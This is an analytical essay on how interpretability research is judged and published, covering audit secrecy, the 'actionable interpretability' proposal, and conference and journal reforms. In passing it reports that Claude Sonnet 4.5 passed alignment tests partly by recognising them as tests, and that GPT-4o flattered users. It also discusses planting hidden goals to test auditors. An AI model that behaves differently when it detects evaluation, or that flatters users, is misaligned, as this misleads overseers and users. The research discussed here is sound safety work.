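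Hobbhahn and Chan's rule is sensible but hard to apply. Few people who read about induction heads could have predicted that they would help someone design a rival to the transformer. Sharing work only with a few trusted readers also leaves fewer people to criticize it. Forum readers with no special standing corrected the first account of the logit lens, and it took many separate groups to find the faults of sparse autoencoders.

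Since 2023, the link between interpretability research and capabilities has become easier to see, for example in work on steering mathematical reasoning and in Alibaba Cloud's Qwen-Scope. No one has measured whether these capability uses outweigh the benefits for safety.

Companies now justify withholding evidence by saying that it could accelerate other developers. In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which NPR credits with raising concern about AI that builds more powerful AI. Anthropic gave this reason for redacting most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Those developers are also Anthropic's competitors, so the same redactions could serve both safety and its commercial interests. Later that month, however, OpenAI released data on how its models' perplexity had changed over time.

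### What secrecy does to the public record

These rules can mislead readers even if nobody hides an embarrassing result. Suppose assessors audit ten models and find serious problems in four, and the company responsibly decides not to release three of those four. If the assessors can publish only on released models, as in Transluce's agreement, readers see six clean audits and one bad one. The rate of serious problems appears to be 14%, when the true rate is 40%.

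Published successes are also a selected sample. A company might try an interpretability tool on several models and describe only the one where it worked. But selection can make interpretability look less useful than it is. A developer might keep a good deception detector secret because it gives the company an advantage, or because publishing the details could help someone train a model to evade it. So the small number of public cases in which interpretability changed a release decision is weak evidence about how often this happens.

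### What outsiders can still check

The simplest remedy is a public list of every assessment, made when it begins, with its subject and planned length. If *N* assessments begin, *k* published ones report a serious problem and *m* remain unpublished, then

*k*/*N* ≤ true share with a problem ≤ (*k* + *m*)/*N*

In the example, readers who knew that ten audits had begun could calculate that the share is between 10% and 40%. The range is wide, but it includes the true share, and the company would not have to reveal anything about the three models.

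Assessors can also publish the conditions they worked under. Transluce will do so using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the agreement. An assessor could go further and publish a digital fingerprint of the full report, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. If the report came out years later, readers could confirm that it was the original.

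Outsiders can test an interpretability method on open-weight models. A company could show whether the method also works on its secret model by planting hidden goals in some copies, letting assessors search for them without knowing which copies had been changed, and publishing the number of goals found and the number of false alarms. Those two figures would reveal little about how the company trains its models.

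Some information about unreleased models can also reach the public. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report after the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically, independently of product releases, so a company cannot avoid scrutiny of a model simply by keeping it internal.

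## Proposals to judge interpretability by its use

Better access to AI models would let researchers study more of them, but reviewers could keep rewarding the same kinds of paper. In May 2026 Hadas Orgad and 11 co-authors, including Mosbach, Saphra, Wiegreffe and Barez, proposed changing what reviewers reward. Their position paper, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argues that the field has plenty of methods but no shared way to judge whether they are useful, and that researchers get more credit for new methods than for applications.

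This account of the incentives is plausible, but the paper offers little data to support it. It cites the survey by Mosbach and colleagues as evidence that interpretability mostly influences other researchers' ideas. It does not compare how reviewers score papers with and without applications.

### What makes research actionable

Orgad and colleagues call interpretability research actionable if it produces insights about an AI model that guide actions towards goals outside interpretability. An action is a decision that someone would not have made without the insight. Finding a circuit qualifies if it leads a developer to remove faulty training data, but not if it only helps researchers find another circuit.

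Actionability has two dimensions. *Concreteness* is how precisely a paper describes the action. "Could inform safety research" is near the bottom of the scale, and exact instructions are at the top. *Validation* is the strength of the evidence that the action achieves something outside interpretability. Orgad and colleagues place the Mary-and-John circuit low on both, though they stress that the field needs such exploratory work. Model editing is high on both. Researchers found that some layers act like a memory, matching patterns in the text to stored information. Other researchers used this finding to correct individual facts by changing the model's weights.

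Orgad and colleagues object to comparing interpretability methods only with one another, which they call "grading on a curve". They want researchers to compare them with prompting and fine-tuning as well, as *AxBench* did. They also want interventions to have specific effects. For example, changing a neuron that controls the tone of a review should not change its facts. Insights should apply to other models without researchers having to rediscover them. If a tool explains a model's predictions to doctors, they think researchers should run experiments to test whether the doctors make better decisions with it.

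Practical tests can also show whether an explanation is true. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda warns that researchers without an objective task can easily fool themselves.

Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Orgad and colleagues list among their examples of high concreteness and high validation, illustrates the criterion. The insight was that the model scored perfectly on alignment tests partly because it recognised them as tests. The action was to trust the score less, and Orgad and colleagues explicitly count better-calibrated trust as an improvement. The audit was concrete because anyone with the weights could subtract the same direction from the model's activations.

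The audit is highly concrete but appears only moderately well validated. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* compares the method with sparse autoencoders, which is a lenient standard. An ordinary baseline would be to rewrite the tests to look more realistic. It is also unclear how specific the effect was, because the direction may have contained concepts related to misbehaviour.

### What reviewers said at the workshop

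The position paper grew partly out of a workshop at ICML in July 2025. The workshop's programme entry, *Actionable Interpretability*, lists seven organisers, all of whom later co-wrote the paper. They report that 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who considered the work insufficiently actionable.

The figure shows that even researchers who chose a workshop on practical use often failed to persuade all their reviewers that their work was useful. It does not show that a fifth of interpretability research is useless. Researchers who submitted elsewhere might do worse, since they had less reason to think about applications. A paper was also counted if only one reviewer complained, so if each paper had three reviewers, the complaint might have appeared in as few as 7% of reviews. The figure also cannot show that ordinary conferences under-reward applications, because it was not compared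 with reviews at the main conference.

In its call for papers, the Workshop on Actionable Interpretability invited submissions questioning whether actionability should be a goal at all. *Is interpretability for control or for science* (2025), an attendee's account, describes a closing panel on how to interest other fields in interpretability. One panellist joked that people who did not believe in scientific understanding could "go add more GPUs or something". The audience applauded, but every panellist then admitted the matter was more complicated.

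The attendee thought the discussion had neglected the shortage of experts in the fields where people use AI. One interpretable medical model associated asthma with a lower risk of death among pneumonia patients. A doctor can recognise that this correlation doesn't show that asthma protects people, but the attendee doubted that researchers could easily automate such judgements. If the attendee is right, new reviewing criteria will achieve little in medicine unless interpretability researchers also find doctors to work with.

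The Workshop on Actionable Interpretability (2026) ran again in October 2026 at COLM, a conference on language models. It asked for work that goes beyond theoretical analysis and demonstrates concrete improvements.

### The case for curiosity

David Bau of Northeastern University answered Google DeepMind's practical turn with a story about Venetian glass in *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025). In his telling, the glassmakers of Murano were doing useful work in 1600, making spectacles that let people with poor eyesight keep working. When Galileo heard about the Dutch spyglass in 1609, he built his own and improved its magnification from threefold to twentyfold. He showed Venice's senators distant ships, and they doubled his salary. He then pointed the instrument at the sky, where it had no practical use, and saw moons orbiting Jupiter.

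Bau divides interpretability research into three kinds. Adversarial research, like a lie detector, is meant to detect gaps between what a model outputs and what it represents internally. Empowerment research helps people learn from AI. Bau considers it the most important kind and recommends a study by Lisa Schut and colleagues, who extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero that human players could learn. Scientific research investigates what thinking, belief and meaning are. For thousands of years, humans were the only clear example of rational thought. AI is a second, and researchers can take it apart and inspect every calculation. Bau thinks researchers should pursue these questions even without a practical reason.

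A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, because he had long worked on the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed, revised the post and replied that some questions matter more than others. This concession allows people to ask curiosity-driven researchers which important question their work addresses, even if the researchers cannot name an application.

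The story also supports practical work more than Bau suggests, because people had improved lenses to sell spectacles and the senators rewarded Galileo for a military use. One famous success cannot show how often curiosity leads nowhere. Still, the story illustrates Richard Ngo's reply to Segerie that the largest benefits of research may be impossible to foresee. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* goes further, arguing that planning for impact steers people away from important science.

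Orgad and colleagues say they do not disagree with Bau. They want the field to keep track of actionability without demanding it from every paper. Reviewers may demand it anyway. If a review form asked about practical use, researchers doing exploratory work could reasonably expect lower scores and might choose other projects, even if the conference officially welcomed both exploratory and practical work.

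### A more practical defence

Christopher Potts of Stanford, a co-author of *AxBench* and of the study of filler-gap sentences, defends interpretability partly by its results. He wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* in August 2025 for a meeting organised by Goodfire and Anthropic. Potts responds to the sceptical view that neural networks are too complex for people to understand. He argues that people built these systems, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on. His argument is only partly reassuring, because nobody designed a network's mechanisms.

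Potts offers several examples in reply to people who say interpretability has not improved AI. In 2013 two researchers used a new way of explaining image models to find a better model. The discovery of induction heads later helped researchers design alternatives to the transformer. Potts also counts less formal analysis, such as studies of how transformers keep track of word order, which helped transformers handle much longer texts. These are real successes, but if any careful study of a model counts as interpretability, almost every improvement in AI can count in its favour.

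Potts is less confident about interpretability's contribution to safety. When GPT-4o began flattering users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed the problem by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuits or activations to find the cause. Potts concluded that interpretability still had no safety success story.

If Potts's livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely first on large teams trying to make the model misbehave. Potts expects such tests to break down eventually, and so would also invest in interpretability for the long term. Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5, published soon after Potts made this prediction, is an example of such tests breaking down.

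### When useful research does not improve safety

Potts's recommendations include more "concrete wins" in improving models and a move to "diversify away from AI safety". Both could attract more supporters to interpretability. They also show why a finding can be useful without being relevant to safety. Under Orgad and colleagues' definition, a discovery that makes a chatbot better at mathematics can be just as actionable as one that helps detect when it is lying. The posters at the Workshop on Actionable Interpretability (2025) included a benchmark for deception probes and a study of how transformers learn to represent word order.

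Some researchers think safety is the only proper goal for actionable interpretability. Some, including Segerie and Soares, also see performance gains as a risk because they could bring dangerous AI sooner. Orgad and colleagues prefer a broader goal centred on the people who use AI, which includes safety and performance. They cite the influence of induction heads on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, as a success, though a researcher worried about the pace of AI development could see it as an example of that risk.

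A reward for usefulness could therefore pull research away from safety. A researcher can quickly test whether steering raises a mathematics score, but has no comparable score for reducing the risk of a concealed goal. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that researchers competing for such a reward would favour gains that are easier to measure.

The definition also fits some safety research badly. Suppose auditors search thoroughly for a hidden goal, find nothing, and the company releases the model as planned. Under a strict reading of the definition, the audit was not actionable because it changed no decision. It could still qualify by giving people better grounds to trust the model, but only if they can judge how thorough the search was. Conferences could reduce both problems by asking authors to report benefits to safety and performance separately, and by counting a well-tested null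 result as a benefit to safety.

### Changes to conferences and journals

Several venues have changed what they accept, mostly for reasons that have little to do with interpretability. Nobody appears to have measured whether any of these changes affects which interpretability questions researchers study.

| Change | Status in December 2026 | What anyone has measured |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution types at NeurIPS | Adopted in 2026 | No effect so far |
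| Position-paper tracks at ICML and NeurIPS | Adopted | The kinds of argument in 191 papers from 2025 |
| Reproducibility standard for safety claims at NeurIPS | Proposed | Nothing, since it is not in force |
| Conference presentation of journal papers at NeurIPS | Adopted | The number of papers |
| Blog post track at ICLR and alignment track at AAAI | Adopted | No effect so far |
| A journal for alignment research | Reviewing invited papers | Informal observations from a trial of paid reviewing |

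The contribution types cover Bau's kind of research, negative results and practical uses. NeurIPS (2026) describes "Concept & Feasibility" papers as presenting highly original ideas too large to validate in a single paper. Its example is capsule networks, a 2017 design that researchers tested on simple images without exploring everything it might do. An ambitious theory of how models represent goals could fit, although the standard for originality is high. Authors cannot change a paper's type after submission, so acceptance rates by type would show whether reviewers treat unusual work fairly.

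Position papers let researchers argue about what the field should do. In the first year of its position paper track, NeurIPS fully considered 496 papers and accepted 40, about 8% (NeurIPS, 2025). When it announced changes for the second year, NeurIPS (2026) acknowledged that about 35% of the reviewers had been unresponsive. The track now gives more weight to evidence and the quality of the argument, and less to whether a paper will provoke discussion.

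Yang, Li and Liu (2026), in *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, used a language model to classify the 191 submissions they could obtain with reviews. They judged that 74.9% mainly proposed improvements to an existing practice, such as a better benchmark, and that 17.3% proposed a new direction. A person who classified the papers without seeing the model's answers agreed with it 81% of the time. Papers tied more closely to concrete material, such as a dataset or a proposed experiment, did not receive reliably higher scores (the correlation was 0.04). Only one paper explicitly stated what evidence would undermine its position.

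Yang and colleagues suggest that reviewers find criticism of current practice easier to check than a proposal about the field's future, and that authors anticipate this. They cannot test this explanation with their data, which cover all 40 papers that NeurIPS accepted but only 55 of the 456 it rejected after full consideration, because the rest are not public. They also do not analyse interpretability separately. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* would probably fall into the majority category, since it proposes that researchers evaluate existing work differently.

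Yang and colleagues want conferences to encourage new directions by requesting them explicitly and judging them by separate criteria. They would also require every author to name an observation that would count against the paper's main claim. This rule would be easy to adopt and would suit arguments about interpretability, where people often disagree about what counts as success.

### Checking safety claims

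*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for papers that claim an advanced model is safe enough. Authors would list each such claim, the exact model version tested and the materials needed to check the result. They would normally publish those materials, but a confidential panel could examine them instead if publication were dangerous. If even the panel could not see the evidence, authors could mention the result as background but not use it to argue that a model was safe to release.

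The plan would start with a checklist. In the second year, the panel would review at most five papers, and in the third, NeurIPS would add public labels and penalties. For an audit like that of Sonnet 4.5, the rule would require Anthropic either to let independent experts check the evidence or to weaken its conclusions. But Anthropic could avoid the rule by publishing on its own site. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that companies want the legitimacy of peer review, but this reply is weak for interpretability, where company teams already publish influential work without peer review.

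The rule could improve the evidence behind safety claims. But it would also be easier to satisfy for open-weight models, so it could encourage academics to avoid closed models, which are often the ones the public most needs to know about.

### Journals with different criteria

Researchers can submit to TMLR without waiting for conferences to change their criteria. TMLR asks whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested, and does not require novelty. These criteria suit replications and careful comparisons. In 2026 NeurIPS made journal publication more attractive by letting authors present their journal papers at the conference. This gives authors some of the visibility of a conference paper, and they don't have to satisfy the conference's reviewers. Of the 88 papers in the journal track, 64 came from TMLR, according to NeurIPS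 (2026).

Other venues have added tracks. ICLR publishes reviewed blog posts, partly because competition for conference places gives researchers a reason to oversell their results. AAAI, a long-established AI conference, created a special track on alignment for its 2026 meeting. Language Log's *Alignment* includes the track's call for papers. An alignment track could give a deception study more suitable reviewers, but it could also separate those reviewers further from specialists in interpretability.

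The new Alignment Journal began inviting selected papers in 2026 and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Its criteria are nearly the opposite of the actionability movement's. A paper must improve people's principled understanding of AI, and its main claim should still matter without reference to the particular model or dataset. Papers need not be strictly novel, and negative results are welcome. Better performance alone is not enough, which avoids rewarding interpretability for making models more powerful.

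The journal will reject some interpretability papers without review, including those that report what researchers found in a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. It might reject the Mary-and-John study for this reason. The journal also lists benchmark papers as likely rejections, which would seem to exclude *AuditBench*, although it welcomes rigorous studies of misalignment in the most advanced models. It could therefore encourage theories of when an audit is trustworthy, but it may be less suited to publishing the audits themselves.

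Authors cannot publish the same work in both the journal and a conference, so a student must decide whether a new journal will impress employers. The journal's advisers include Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026. If respected researchers also publish there, others will have more reason to do so, as Wang, Wu and Xu's model of publication choices predicts.

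The Alignment Journal's editors also hope to get better reviews by paying for them, probably $500 to $2,000 each. They plan to pay a reviewer $1,500 for writing an excellent review of a 20-page paper, delivering it two weeks early, and writing a public summary of the paper's strengths and weaknesses. Readers could use such a summary to judge how far to trust an interpretability result, which they can't do from the paper's acceptance alone.

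The organisers tried a cheaper version at their 2025 ODYSSEY conference, offering $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 for a summary. Authors and reviewers rarely clashed over the summaries. First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to reply after the conference. The conference had also set deadlines, so the organisers could not tell whether the money had made a difference.
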